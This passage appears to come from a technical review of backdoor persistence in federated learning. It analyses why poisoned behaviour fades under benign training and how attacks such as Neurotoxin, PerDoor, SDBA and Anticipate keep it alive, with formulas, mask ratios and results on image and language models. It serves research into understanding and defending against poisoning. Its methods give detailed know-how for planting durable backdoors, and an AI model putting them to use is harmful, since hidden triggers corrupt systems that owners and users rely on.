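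In the published experiments, even this effect was absent. The clipping limit started at 2 or more and grew during training, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ was always above 200. At that ratio, the factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-8000}$, so the largest trigger the method could certify did not grow with more rounds. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in computing $\Phi$, but exact arithmetic would hardly have helped, since the true factors are also practically 1. They recommend a smaller ratio, which requires tighter clipping or more noise and can reduce the model's accuracy. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), the noise needed to stop the F3BA attack in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

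The upper bound also does not predict the actual distance between the clean and poisoned models. That distance can shrink much faster than the bound, so a constant bound does not mean that the backdoor persists. When Xie and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, the measured distance shrank after the attack, although the bound barely moved. The likely reason is that a convex loss draws both models towards the same solution, which would be an effect of benign training that the theorem does not capture.

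### When training protects the backdoor

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a related kind of training, graph continual learning. Here a model learns a series of tasks on networks of linked items, and special methods keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. The attacker poisons only the first task. The paper proves an upper limit on the backdoor loss after all later tasks. This limit is the sum of the clean loss on the first task, the increase in that loss that the training method allows, the initial gap between backdoor and clean loss, and terms that grow with the size of the later updates.

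If an attacker makes the initial gap small by aligning the backdoor's gradient with the clean one, any method that preserves the first task also preserves the backdoor. On a 35-task benchmark, the team's attack still had an ASR of 98.7% at the end, while eight older attacks had about 3%. This comparison is hard to interpret because average clean accuracy in the runs with the older attacks was between 14% and 19%, against 78% without an attack, so those models had forgotten most of what they had learned, not just the backdoor. The limit becomes loose over long training because it grows with every update.

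The theory could be tested in federated learning by comparing FedAvg with aggregation methods that borrow techniques from continual learning to stop clients with different data from undoing one another's progress. If the theory holds there, an aligned backdoor should last longer under these methods than under FedAvg.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues informally that the further malicious updates lie from benign ones, the more clean training steps it takes to remove the backdoor. The argument is about a server that fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset, but it should also apply to benign-only rounds. It conflicts with the curvature account when a backdoor moves the model a long way into a narrow valley. Such a backdoor should be durable by the distance argument but fragile by the curvature argument.

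### Telling the accounts apart

The shape of the fading curve can help distinguish overwriting from drift. If the risk of overwriting is constant, the attack success rate (ASR) loses the same fraction of its remaining value in every round, so it falls fastest at the start. If the model instead drifts away from a minimum, the ASR should hardly change until the backdoor loss is high enough to alter the model's predictions, and then fall.

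Near the minimum, the increase in backdoor loss is proportional to the number of rounds if the model drifts randomly, and to the square of that number if it drifts steadily in one direction. Cutting the curvature by a factor of 3.5 should therefore multiply the backdoor's lifespan by 3.5 under random drift, but only by about 1.9 under directed drift, assuming the curvature along its path falls equally. Neurotoxin's result on CIFAR-10 matches the figure for random drift, and its result on Sentiment140 is closer to the figure for directed drift.

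A tenfold increase in the benign learning rate should shorten a backdoor's lifespan by about 90% under directed drift and 99% under random drift. When Lachnit and Karame raised the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the 50%-lifespan fell by 87% for the A3FL attack, 97% for DarkFed, and 100% for Chameleon and FCBA. These results confirm that the learning rate matters, but they can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of drift, because the higher rate also applied during the attack and weakened the backdoors before the attacker left.

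Dai and Li ran a sharper test by removing whole classes of images from the benign clients' data. If gradient conflict causes the fading, removing examples whose gradients oppose the backdoor should slow it, and removing unrelated examples should make little difference. If the cause is purely random drift, the choice of classes should not matter, as long as the updates stay the same size.

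## Experiments that isolate the causes of fading

### Deleting images from the benign data

Dai and Li made the attacker's task unusually easy so that any later fading would come from benign training. At round 3000, the attacker replaced the entire global model with a poisoned one and left. The backdoor made a CIFAR-10 classifier label cars in front of vertically striped walls as birds, and the attacker had seven such pictures to train on. The interferers were therefore all other pictures of cars, and the facilitators were pictures of birds. Dai and Li then repeated the run several times, each time deleting one kind of image from the data of the benign clients that trained after the attack.

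Deleting interferers made the backdoor last much longer, while deleting facilitators made it fade sooner. Deleting other images made hardly any difference, so neither the amount of data nor purely random drift can explain the pattern.

The example of green cars labelled as dogs helps to explain both effects. Suppose the last layer of the network receives two features of each image, car shape and green paint, and computes the score for "dog" minus the score for "car" as

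$$a \cdot \text{shape} + b \cdot \text{green}$$

A positive total means "dog". A green car has both features and scores $a + b$, while an ordinary car scores $a$. If the attacker's training ends at $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the model classifies every car as a dog. Benign clients then train on ordinary cars and push $a$ down to, say, $-3$. The green car's total falls to $-2$, which removes the backdoor even though no benign client trained on a green car. If the attacker's training ends at $a = -3$ and $b = 5$ instead, the model already classifies ordinary cars correctly. Benign clients then have little to correct, and the green car's total stays at 2.

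Training on pictures of dogs has the opposite effect, because it raises the "dog" score for any feature that dogs share with the poisoned cars. Dai and Li describe this as reintroducing the backdoor's information after the attacker has left.

The same results could also arise because the model stops predicting classes that are missing from the benign clients' data. Image classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the class and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training on an image therefore raises the score of its own class and lowers the others. If no benign client has images of cars, nothing raises the "car" score, and the model may gradually stop answering "car" to any picture. That would protect the backdoor even if ordinary cars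 had no special resemblance to the poisoned ones. Likewise, a model that no longer sees birds may stop answering "bird" to any picture, including those with a striped wall. Dai and Li plot only the backdoor's accuracy in these runs, so it is unclear how much the model forgot about ordinary cars and birds.

### The share of poisoned images

In a related test, Dai and Li varied how many of the 64 images in each of the attacker's training batches were poisoned. One copy of each of the seven pictures makes up 11% of a batch. Poisoning more of the batch lowered the backdoor's average accuracy and made it fade sooner.

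The team's explanation is overfitting. A model trained only on poisoned images ($a = 1$ and $b = 1$ above) does not need to learn what distinguishes them from ordinary cars, so almost any benign image can then disturb the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the same problem with a pixel-pattern trigger. Their attacker needed 20,000 benign images to keep the model from overfitting and classifying most inputs as birds.

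The test does not show whether the harm comes from too much poison or from too few ordinary car images to interfere. The batch size was fixed, so every extra poisoned image replaced a benign one. If all ten classes are equally common, a batch with 7 poisoned images contains about six ordinary cars, a batch with 32 contains about three, and a fully poisoned batch contains none. Adding poisoned images while keeping the number of ordinary cars constant would separate the two causes.

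Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images in the attacker's training data for their airline backdoor. The attack was weak when very few of the images were poisoned and also when all of them were. Because the attacker kept returning to training, these results do not show how the share affects the backdoor's lifespan after the attacker leaves.

A later experiment on a language model suggests that the relationship between how a backdoor is planted and how long it lasts is complicated. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used ordinary centralised training to plant a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch and the number of clean batches between poisoned ones, then trained on clean data for at least 1,700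 steps. Three mixtures all started with an ASR near 100% but faded differently. The ASR of one mixture fell faster than that of another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the team did not propose a rule.

### Common and rare triggers

The attacker's choice of trigger also affects how often benign data interferes with the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that common trigger phrases, such as "like driving", faded sooner because they occur in benign clients' text, which overwrites the backdoor. Backdoors also faded sooner when the word to be predicted was relatively rare, such as "Jeep". The team suggested that a network overfits more easily to an unusual context with a common ending. Facilitators could also explain this, since a common word appears in many benign sentences and each one raises the word's score.

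Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of frequency. They shortened one of their offensive triggers from three words to two and then to one, attacking for 80 rounds each time. The baseline attack's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then to 32. A single word is more common than any phrase that contains it, so the result fits the frequency explanation. But shortening the trigger also makes the attacker's task harder, because the model has to supply the rest of the phrase.

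Rare triggers seem to prolong a backdoor only if the attacker has had time to establish it. One of Zhang and colleagues' trigger sets uses common words about skin colour, and another uses phrases about roads in named places, some of them rare. After 40 rounds of attack, the baseline's lifespan was 17 rounds for the skin-colour triggers and 18 for the road triggers. After 60 rounds, it was 25 for the skin-colour triggers and 63 for the road triggers.

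For images, Dai and Li measured the baseline attack with seven triggers on CIFAR-10. The threshold used to measure lifespan is 50% for every trigger except the airline planes, where it is 60%. The airline-plane backdoor's lifespan would be at least as long if measured at 50%.

| Trigger | Rounds of attack | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Car with racing stripes | 230 | 70 |
| Green car | 230 | 74 |
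| Car in front of a striped wall | 230 | 205 |
| One airline's planes (edge-case) | 230 | 336 |
| Pixel pattern, widely varying positions | 40 | 438 |
| Pixel pattern, slightly varying positions | 40 | 646 |
| Pixel pattern, fixed | 40 | 912 |

The edge-case backdoor outlasted the three car backdoors. Dai and Li attribute this to the planes having less in common with the interferers. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the racing-stripe backdoor lasted no longer than the green-car one, even though CIFAR-10 has 21 pictures of cars with racing stripes and 30 of green cars. Dai and Li point out that the stripes vary in colour and position, whereas the walls look much alike. The two varying pixel patterns support the view that variation makes a backdoor fade sooner. They differ only in how far the pixels move, and the more variable pattern faded first.

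The number of interferers also does not determine a backdoor's lifespan on its own. The attacker added the pixel patterns to randomly chosen images and labelled them all as birds, so benign images from nine of the ten classes were interferers. These backdoors still lasted longest, even though their attacks were the shortest. A pixel pattern is easy to distinguish from the rest of an image, and benign training on unmarked images does little to remove the backdoor.

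Research on language models outside federated learning gives further reason to doubt that common triggers always fade faster. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) planted triggers in a pretrained model that other people would later fine-tune. The team initially chose rare words because they assumed fine-tuning would erase common ones more easily, but their tests contradicted this. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker picks triggers that appear often in later training data. The trigger then appears often enough during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to strengthen the backdoor. When a trigger is common, later training has more chances to strengthen or weaken the backdoor, depending on whether that training favours or opposes the attacker's output. In a federated keyboard model, benign users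 mostly continue a common phrase with words other than the attacker's, so common triggers should usually fade faster.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Zhang and colleagues reported the largest difference in backdoor lifespan that researchers have attributed to benign data. Their attacker relabelled 512 images from one class as another, which is a base-case backdoor because benign clients hold correctly labelled images of the same class. The baseline attack's lifespan was 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images split among 100 classes instead of 10. The team attributes the longer lifespan on CIFAR-100 to each benign client having fewer examples of the class under attack.

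The numbers fit this explanation quite well. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, and the team simulated 1,000 clients, with ten training in each round. If the images were split evenly, each round would use 500 of them, including about 50 interferers on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. The backdoor lasted about eight times as long on CIFAR-100, where interferers were ten times rarer. Facilitators were also ten times rarer there, which should have shortened the backdoor's life, so interferers would have to matter more than facilitators for the explanation to hold.

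But the two experiments differed in other ways. The attack lasted 250 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100, which should have favoured CIFAR-10 and so cannot explain the gap. A more serious problem is clean accuracy, which was 67.5% on CIFAR-10 and 39.9% on CIFAR-100 when the attack began. Between the end of the attack and the end of the backdoor's lifespan, it rose from 65.2% to 76.9% in 116 rounds on CIFAR-10, but only from 47.5% to 53.1% in 943 rounds on CIFAR-100, so it improved about 17 times as fast per round on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 model's parameters also moved much faster, drift alone could explain a large part of the difference in lifespan.

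Dai and Li found a much smaller gap with the baseline attack. Two backdoors on CIFAR-100 lasted 133 and 170 rounds, while the three car backdoors on CIFAR-10 lasted 70, 74 and 205. CIFAR-100 may still be the easier target, because the attacks on it ran for only 100 to 150 rounds, compared with 230 on CIFAR-10, but these results don't suggest an eightfold difference.

A comparison within CIFAR-100 avoids most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested an edge-case backdoor on that dataset, using images of the airline's planes. The edge-case and base-case attacks both began in round 1800 and lasted 200 rounds, and the baseline models had similar clean accuracy when the attacks ended (46.4% and 47.5%, respectively). The edge-case backdoor faded too slowly for the team to measure its lifespan, so it evidently outlasted the base-case backdoor, which lasted 943 rounds. This is better evidence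 that benign examples matter than the comparison between datasets, although the two backdoors also differ in their images and target labels.

### Parameters or examples

Zhang and colleagues attribute fading to conflict over parameters, while Dai and Li attribute it to conflict over examples. These explanations largely describe the same process at two levels. Benign examples affect the backdoor only by changing parameters, and the inner product of the backdoor and benign gradients is the same whether its terms are grouped by parameter or by example.

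In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Each client changes the embeddings only of words in its own data, so a backdoor with a rare trigger is stored partly in parameters that few clients change. An image classifier, by contrast, passes all pictures through the same filters, so training on frogs also changes parameters that a backdoor about cars relies on.

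The explanations differ on whether the direction of benign changes matters or only their size. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that benign training changes most, whether those changes would weaken or strengthen the backdoor. The backdoor faded sooner when birds were deleted from the benign data, which counts against an explanation based only on size. If only size mattered, the deletion should have made little difference or even helped the backdoor, because fewer examples would have disturbed its parameters. The result counts against that explanation even if the backdoor faded because the model forgot birds altogether, since that is also an effect of direction.

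Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that, after a single injection, the accuracy of their image backdoors dropped and then rose again without any new poison, which random overwriting cannot easily explain. They suggest that benign clients, with their higher learning rate, first moved the model away from the attacker's solution, and that the model then often converged on another solution that also contained the backdoor. Word-prediction backdoors showed no such drop, which they attributed to the rarely updated embeddings.

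The parameters thus seem to determine how strongly benign training can affect a backdoor, and the examples seem to determine whether that effect harms it. The evidence for the role of examples is more limited, since the deletion tests covered one backdoor on one dataset. In 2026, Seddik and colleagues still attributed fading to catastrophic forgetting in general, without separating these causes.

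None of these studies independently varied the examples in the benign data and the parameters that benign training could change. A simulation could do so by starting many runs from one saved copy of a backdoored model. Half of the runs would keep all the cars in the benign data, and the other half would replace most of them with other images, leaving enough for the model to still recognize cars. In some runs of each half, the server would discard all benign changes to the parameters that the backdoor depends on most. In others, it would discard changes to an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. If cars harm the backdoor through the parameters it depends on, protecting those parameters should remove most of the increase in lifespan that comes from having fewer cars. If the increase remains, the conflict must arise elsewhere in the network. In a final set of runs, the server would rescale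 the benign updates to the same length for both versions of the data, so any remaining difference in lifespan would have to come from the direction of the updates.

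## Neurotoxin: placing the backdoor in rarely changed parameters

Zhang and colleagues based Neurotoxin on the assumption that a backdoor lasts longer in parameters that benign clients barely change. The attacker trains on poisoned data as in the baseline attack, but does not update the small share of parameters that changed most in the previous round. This restriction adds one line to the training procedure, and an attacker can combine it with other ways of planting a backdoor.

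### Forecasting benign updates

Neurotoxin relies on a finding from earlier research on gradient compression that a few coordinates, the entries for individual parameters, account for most of an update's length. Suppose an update has 1,000 coordinates, ten of size 1 and 990 of size 0.05. Its squared length is $10 \times 1^2 + 990 \times 0.05^2 = 12.475$, and the ten large coordinates contribute 80% of it. By leaving those ten parameters alone, an attacker gives up only 1% of the parameters but avoids most of the change the update makes.

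The attacker can't see future updates, so Neurotoxin uses the last global update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$, to predict the next benign one. Research on saving bandwidth supports this choice. In some federated systems, clients send only the largest coordinates of their updates, and *Time-Correlated Sparsification for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) notes that the positions of these coordinates are correlated over time. The method in *Time-Correlated Sparsification for Efficient Over-the-Air Model Aggregation in Wireless Federated Learning* (2022) selects the largest coordinates of the last global update, as Neurotoxin does, but transmits them instead of avoiding them.

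To make a backdoor last, an attacker must predict the large coordinates much further ahead than is needed to save bandwidth. The set of large coordinates has to stay roughly the same for as long as the backdoor is meant to last, which may be hundreds of rounds. In the 2021 method, the set changes gradually, and clients try a few new positions each round to keep it up to date.

### One masked step

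In each round of the attack, the malicious client ranks the coordinates of the last global update by absolute size and puts the top $k$% into a set $S$. The percentage $k$ is the mask ratio. The client then trains on poisoned data, but sets the gradient to zero on $S$ before every step:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if } j \in S \\ \theta_j - \eta\, (\nabla L_b(\theta))_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

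Here $\theta_j$ is parameter $j$, and $\eta$ and $L_b$ are again the learning rate and the backdoor loss. Because the mask applies at every step, not just to the finished update, the remaining parameters can adjust to compensate for the frozen ones.

The following example has six parameters, a mask that covers two of them and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
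| Last global update | 0.02 | −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gradient on poisoned data | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Gradient after masking | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Attacker's change | −0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Parameters 2 and 4 account for 99.6% of the squared length of the last global update, so the attacker does not change them. Without the mask, the attacker would have raised parameter 2 by 0.08. If the next benign update resembled the last one, it would lower that parameter by about 0.90 and erase the attacker's change.

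Masking also makes the step less effective. A small step lowers the backdoor loss by about $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient it follows. This is 0.119 for the full gradient and 0.051 for the masked one, so the masked step lowers the loss only 43% as much.

Benign changes to the masked parameters can still damage the backdoor, because the model's output on a triggered input depends on all its parameters, including those the attacker left alone. If the attacker trains until no change to the free parameters reduces the backdoor loss, the gradient of that loss is zero on the free parameters but may still be large on the masked ones. In that case, benign clients make their largest changes to parameters that the backdoor is sensitive to. This problem disappears if the free parameters are enough to bring the backdoor loss close to zero, because the gradient is then small on all parameters.

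### Two meanings of k

Zhang and colleagues define $k$ in two incompatible ways. In their algorithm, the attacker leaves the top $k$% of coordinates untouched, so $k = 5$ allows changes to the other 95%. In their text, the attacker projects the gradient onto the "bottom-k%" coordinates, so $k = 5$ would allow changes to only 5%. Their results fit the algorithm's definition, because they list the baseline attack under $k = 0$, and under the text's definition an attacker with $k = 0$ could not change anything.

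Some later papers repeat the loose wording. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a paper on a backdoor defence, describes Neurotoxin as perturbing only the bottom $k$%. *STAIN-FL*, by Kaur and colleagues, actually does restrict the attacker to the least-updated $k$% of coordinates, with $k$ between 5 and 25, which corresponds to Neurotoxin mask ratios of 75% to 95%.

### Lifespans across ten tasks

The experiments covered ten tasks. Two were next-word prediction on Reddit posts, one with an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads text word by word) and one with the larger GPT-2. Two were sentiment classification, on tweets (Sentiment140) and film reviews (IMDB). The other six were image tasks, two each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Zhang and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 8,000 clients and normally selected ten per round, one of which was malicious during the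 attack. The server clipped every update to the smallest limit that did not interfere with normal training.

Neurotoxin and the baseline attack used the same data, triggers and number of attack rounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mask. The table lists the main backdoor lifespans.

| Task | Attack rounds | Baseline | Neurotoxin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, LSTM, nationalities | 40 | 11 | 67 | 6.1 |
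| Reddit, LSTM, skin colour | 40 | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
| Reddit, LSTM, roads | 40 | 18 | 54 | 3.0 |
| Reddit, LSTM, skin colour, one word | 80 | 32 | 122 | 3.8 |
| Reddit, LSTM, skin colour, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 | 2.8 |
| Sentiment140 | 80 | 278 | 416 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, base-case | 250 | 116 | 279 or 405 | 2.4 or 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, base-case | 200 | 943 | 1,723 | 1.8 |

The relative gain tends to be largest where the baseline fades fastest. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because the trigger phrases about nationalities and skin colour consist of common words, so the baseline places its backdoor in parameters that benign clients update often. The largest gain in rounds, though, was on CIFAR-100, where Neurotoxin added 780 rounds to a backdoor that was already durable.

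Shortening the skin-colour trigger from three words to one cut the baseline's lifespan from 78 rounds to 32 but hardly affected Neurotoxin's, which went from 123 to 122. With two words, Neurotoxin's lifespan was 93 rounds. There is no obvious reason why two words should be the worst length for Neurotoxin, so a difference of 30 rounds may be chance. The published lifespans are single numbers with no measure of how much they vary across runs.

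The test with 100 clients per round is closer to the scale of a real phone network. Only 150 of the 300,000 updates in training were malicious, or one in 2,000. With ten clients per round and the same triggers, a 100-round attack produced lifespans of 108 rounds for the baseline and 173 for Neurotoxin. With 100 clients, the lifespans were 56 and 154, even though the attack lasted 150 rounds. The stronger dilution appears to have hurt the baseline much more than Neurotoxin. Neurotoxin's forecast may also be more accurate in larger rounds, since an average over 100 clients depends less on which clients the server selects.

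The paper reports two lifespans for Neurotoxin with the base-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, 279 rounds in a plot caption and 405 in a table, both against a baseline of 116. Only the table states a mask ratio (5%), so the two lifespans may come from different settings. The close match with the curvature account holds only for the 405-round lifespan.

Neurotoxin's backdoors barely outlasted the baseline's on IMDB, on the EMNIST task that includes letters, and on GPT-2. In each case the baseline backdoor was already easy to insert or slow to fade. Avoiding the parameters that benign updates change helps little when those updates hardly harm the backdoor anyway. The backdoors had no measurable lifespan on the CIFAR-100 edge-case task or the digits-only EMNIST task. Neurotoxin still clearly did better than the baseline on the digits-only task.

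Zhang and colleagues conclude that Neurotoxin makes backdoors last two to five times as long in most cases. Their results clearly support at least a doubling in four of the ten tasks: Reddit with the LSTM, both CIFAR-10 tasks and EMNIST digits. They also say that Neurotoxin doubles the backdoor's lifespan on Sentiment140, but the lifespan they list with Neurotoxin is only 1.5 times the one without it.

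### How much to mask

The main Reddit results use a mask ratio of 5%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with seven ratios and 80 attack rounds. The table shows the backdoor's lifespan at each ratio, with the baseline in the 0% column.

| Triggers | 0% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 44 | 131 | 122 | 197 | 132 | 49 | 40 | 6 |
| Skin colour | 78 | 120 | 187 | 123 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
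| Roads | 124 | 302 | 292 | 235 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 16 |

Masking only 1% of the parameters tripled the backdoor's lifespan for the nationality triggers and more than doubled it for the road triggers. This is good evidence that the backdoor's location matters. Freezing a random 1% would hardly affect the attacker's training, so the gain must come from which parameters the attacker avoids. A run with a random mask would confirm this, and would be even more informative at higher ratios, where restricting the attacker can itself change the outcome.

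At higher ratios, benign updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor, but the backdoor is harder to train. The parameters that benign clients change most are probably important for predicting words in general, including the words in the attacker's phrases. If the attacker can't change them, it has to make larger changes elsewhere, and norm clipping limits the total size of those changes. At a ratio of 45%, the backdoor's lifespan was shorter than the baseline's for all three sets of triggers, although the attacker could still change more than half of the parameters.

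The table does not show whether the backdoors at high ratios faded quickly or never became strong. A lifespan of one round fits either explanation, and the paper does not list the attack success rates (ASRs) at the end of these attacks. If slow training is the problem, a longer attack might make a high ratio worthwhile. Neurotoxin also takes longer than the baseline to reach full success, so its advantage is smaller when the attacker has only a few rounds.

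The best ratio was 5% for the nationality triggers, 3% for the skin-colour triggers and 1% for the road triggers. The comparison of 11 and 67 rounds therefore used the best ratio for its triggers, at least in the longer attack. Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to find a good ratio easily by simulating training on one device with a sample of benign data. That may be optimistic outside 1% to 5%. A ratio of 15% tripled the backdoor's lifespan for the nationality triggers, but cut it from 78 rounds to 22 for the skin-colour triggers on the same model.

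### What the attacker needs

To calculate the last global update, the attacker needs the global model from two consecutive rounds. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because clients still receive the resulting model. But a single phone normally receives the model only when the server selects it. If the phone takes part once every hundred rounds, the difference between the last two models it received is the sum of a hundred updates. For a long-lived backdoor, that sum might even be a better predictor of which parameters will rarely change, since it averages out differences between rounds, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

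In the Neurotoxin experiments, attackers usually took part in consecutive rounds. From the second attack round on, the last global update therefore includes the attacker's own previous contribution as well as the benign ones. This means the forecast of benign behaviour is based partly on the attacker's own changes, and the mask may cover some of the parameters in which the attacker has just begun to build the backdoor.

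Neurotoxin also requires control over the client's training code, not just its data, because the attacker has to edit the gradient at every step. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker can control about ten times as many clients by poisoning their data as by tampering with their updates. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a longer-lasting backdoor and more malicious clients.

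Finally, the set of heavily updated coordinates has to stay the same after the attacker leaves, even though each round brings in different clients with different data. *PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022) provides direct evidence from a similar attack on an image classifier. The attack targeted parameters that had varied little beforehand, and on average these parameters continued to vary much less than the others afterwards. All clients in that experiment had data of the same kind, so the result may not hold for clients whose data differ.

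### Other rules for selecting parameters

PerDoor chooses parameters using observations from 20 or 30 rounds, whereas Neurotoxin uses a single observation. The malicious clients save the global model each time the server selects them and calculate the variance of each parameter across these copies. They place the backdoor in parameters whose variance is below a threshold and that contribute less than average to the main task. Alam and colleagues measure this contribution by the average gradient of the correct class's score on clean images. As written, their formula keeps the sign of the gradient, so a parameter with a strong negative effect on the score counts as unimportant.

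Of the model's 9.8 million parameters, 64% qualified at a threshold of 0.01, 41% at 0.001 and only 2% at 0.0001. PerDoor used 0.001, which left 59% of the parameters untouched, a higher share than any Zhang and colleagues tried. But the attacker in PerDoor replaced the model in one scaled step and faced no norm clipping in the main experiments.

Alam and colleagues report that PerDoor was 10.5 times as persistent as a conventional single injection and 6.4 times as persistent as a conventional attack that poisoned the model repeatedly before the attacker left. These figures are ratios of average ASR over 5,000 rounds, not of how long the backdoors lasted.

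Much of this advantage may come from the trigger rather than the choice of parameters. The conventional attacks used a fixed cross in the corner of the image, while PerDoor used adversarial perturbations. These are faint patterns that the attacker computes separately for each image to make the current model misclassify it, and they often fool other models too, including ones without a backdoor. In a control run that used the perturbations without changing the selected parameters, the ASR remained fairly high over many rounds. PerDoor did better still, so the parameter changes seem to have helped, but the comparison with the conventional attacks doesn't measure how much.

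*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2023) combines a running average of gradients with a trigger generator, a small neural network that learns to produce barely visible noise for each image. In every round it joins, the malicious client calculates gradients on its own clean data and averages them with those from earlier rounds, so it does not need the last global update. It then restricts the backdoor to the parameters where this average is smallest. The approach works only if the client's data resemble those of the benign clients.

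Nguyen and colleagues compared IBA with an earlier attack that splits a visible trigger among several malicious clients. In the 250 rounds after the attacker left, IBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.5% to 83.2%, while the earlier attack's fell from 69.6% to 42.6%. On handwritten digits, IBA stayed above 99%, while the earlier attack fell from 99.7% to 38.6%. These differences are large, but the attacks also differed in their triggers and number of malicious clients. They did not run IBA without its parameter selection, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

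In *SDBA*, Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) also chose which layers to put the backdoor in. They trained it into one layer of a language model at a time, with the others frozen, and measured how well it worked and how long it lasted. In an LSTM, the backdoor was most effective in the input-to-hidden layer, which processes the current word, but it faded quickly there. The hidden-to-hidden layer, which carries information over from earlier words, was often ineffective alone, but using both layers together made the backdoor last somewhat longer.

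Within these layers, the best mask ratio varied widely. The backdoor lasted longest when the attacker masked 80% of the input-to-hidden layer and none of the hidden-to-hidden layer. In GPT-2, the best approach was to target the first part of each feed-forward block without masking. In T5, another transformer, it was to target the corresponding blocks of the decoder with a 10% mask. A single ratio for the whole model, as in Neurotoxin, may therefore be too high for some layers and too low for others.

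The SDBA paper is not entirely clear about what the method masks. The text refers to coordinates that change frequently, but the algorithm removes the largest entries of the attacker's own poisoned gradient, which may not be the ones that benign clients change most. The discussion also says that less masking worked better for the input-to-hidden layer, but the plots show better results at 80%.

With an LSTM trained on Reddit data and 100 attack rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 3% for 36 rounds with the baseline, 118 with Neurotoxin and 166 with SDBA. These rounds must be counted from the end of the attack, although the paper's formula counts from the start, because the baseline's 36 rounds would otherwise have ended while the attacker was still active. When the server clipped updates, the ASR stayed above 50% for 61 rounds with Neurotoxin and 107 with SDBA.

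SDBA's advantage may be partly due to tuning. Choe and colleagues chose its layers and mask ratios by testing durability on Reddit, then compared the attacks on the same dataset. They don't describe a similar search for Neurotoxin, whose backdoors faded much sooner in their runs than in the original paper.

The surveillance attack in *STAIN-FL* lets the malicious client change far fewer parameters than Neurotoxin does. Kaur and colleagues varied the share of parameters the attacker could change from 5% to 25% and recorded how many benign-only rounds it took for the ASR to settle below 25% under FedAvg.

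| Share of parameters the attacker may change | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attack | 250 | 127 | 58 | 55 | 111 |
| Continuous attack | 53 | 81 | 70 | 95 | 110 |

The most restrictive mask produced the most durable backdoor when the attack was sparse and the least durable one when it was continuous. In sparse attacks, the cumulative number of rounds above 25% also favored restrictive masks, though less strongly, falling from 382 to 293 as the share of parameters the attacker could change rose from 5% to 25%. In continuous attacks, it stayed between 290 and 312. The experiment included no run without a mask, so it can't show whether avoiding heavily updated parameters helped. An attacker can still plant a backdoor while leaving 95% of the parameters untouched, at least in this small system, where the malicious client held more data than any other.

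## Attacks trained to withstand later updates

Neurotoxin predicts which parameters benign clients will change, but its attacker trains the backdoor only for the current round. Other attacks account for the effects of later training in the attacker's optimisation. Anticipate and Chameleon adjust the malicious update but keep the trigger fixed. A3FL, IBA, SPA and DOPA also adjust the trigger, and in some experiments these attacks still worked after 1,000 or more rounds with only benign clients. These results are harder to interpret, because a tuned trigger can also work on a model that was never poisoned.

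### Simulating the coming rounds

In Anticipate, Wen and colleagues let the attacker plan over $k$ future rounds. The attacker submits a model $\theta_{\text{mal}}$, the server averages it with that round's benign models to get $\theta_1$, and further rounds without the attacker produce $\theta_2$ to $\theta_k$. The baseline attack minimises the loss of the submitted model itself. Anticipate minimises the summed loss of the global models that follow:

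$$\theta_{\text{mal}}^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta_{\text{mal}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ L_b(\theta_i) + L_c(\theta_i) \right]$$

Here $L_b$ and $L_c$ are again the backdoor loss and the clean loss.

Each later model depends on $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ through all the training in between. The attacker simulates this training and uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ would alter each $\theta_i$. If a simulated round is a single gradient step on clean data, $\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta \nabla L_c(\theta_i)$, the derivative is

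$$\frac{d\theta_{i+1}}{d\theta_i} = I - \eta H_c$$

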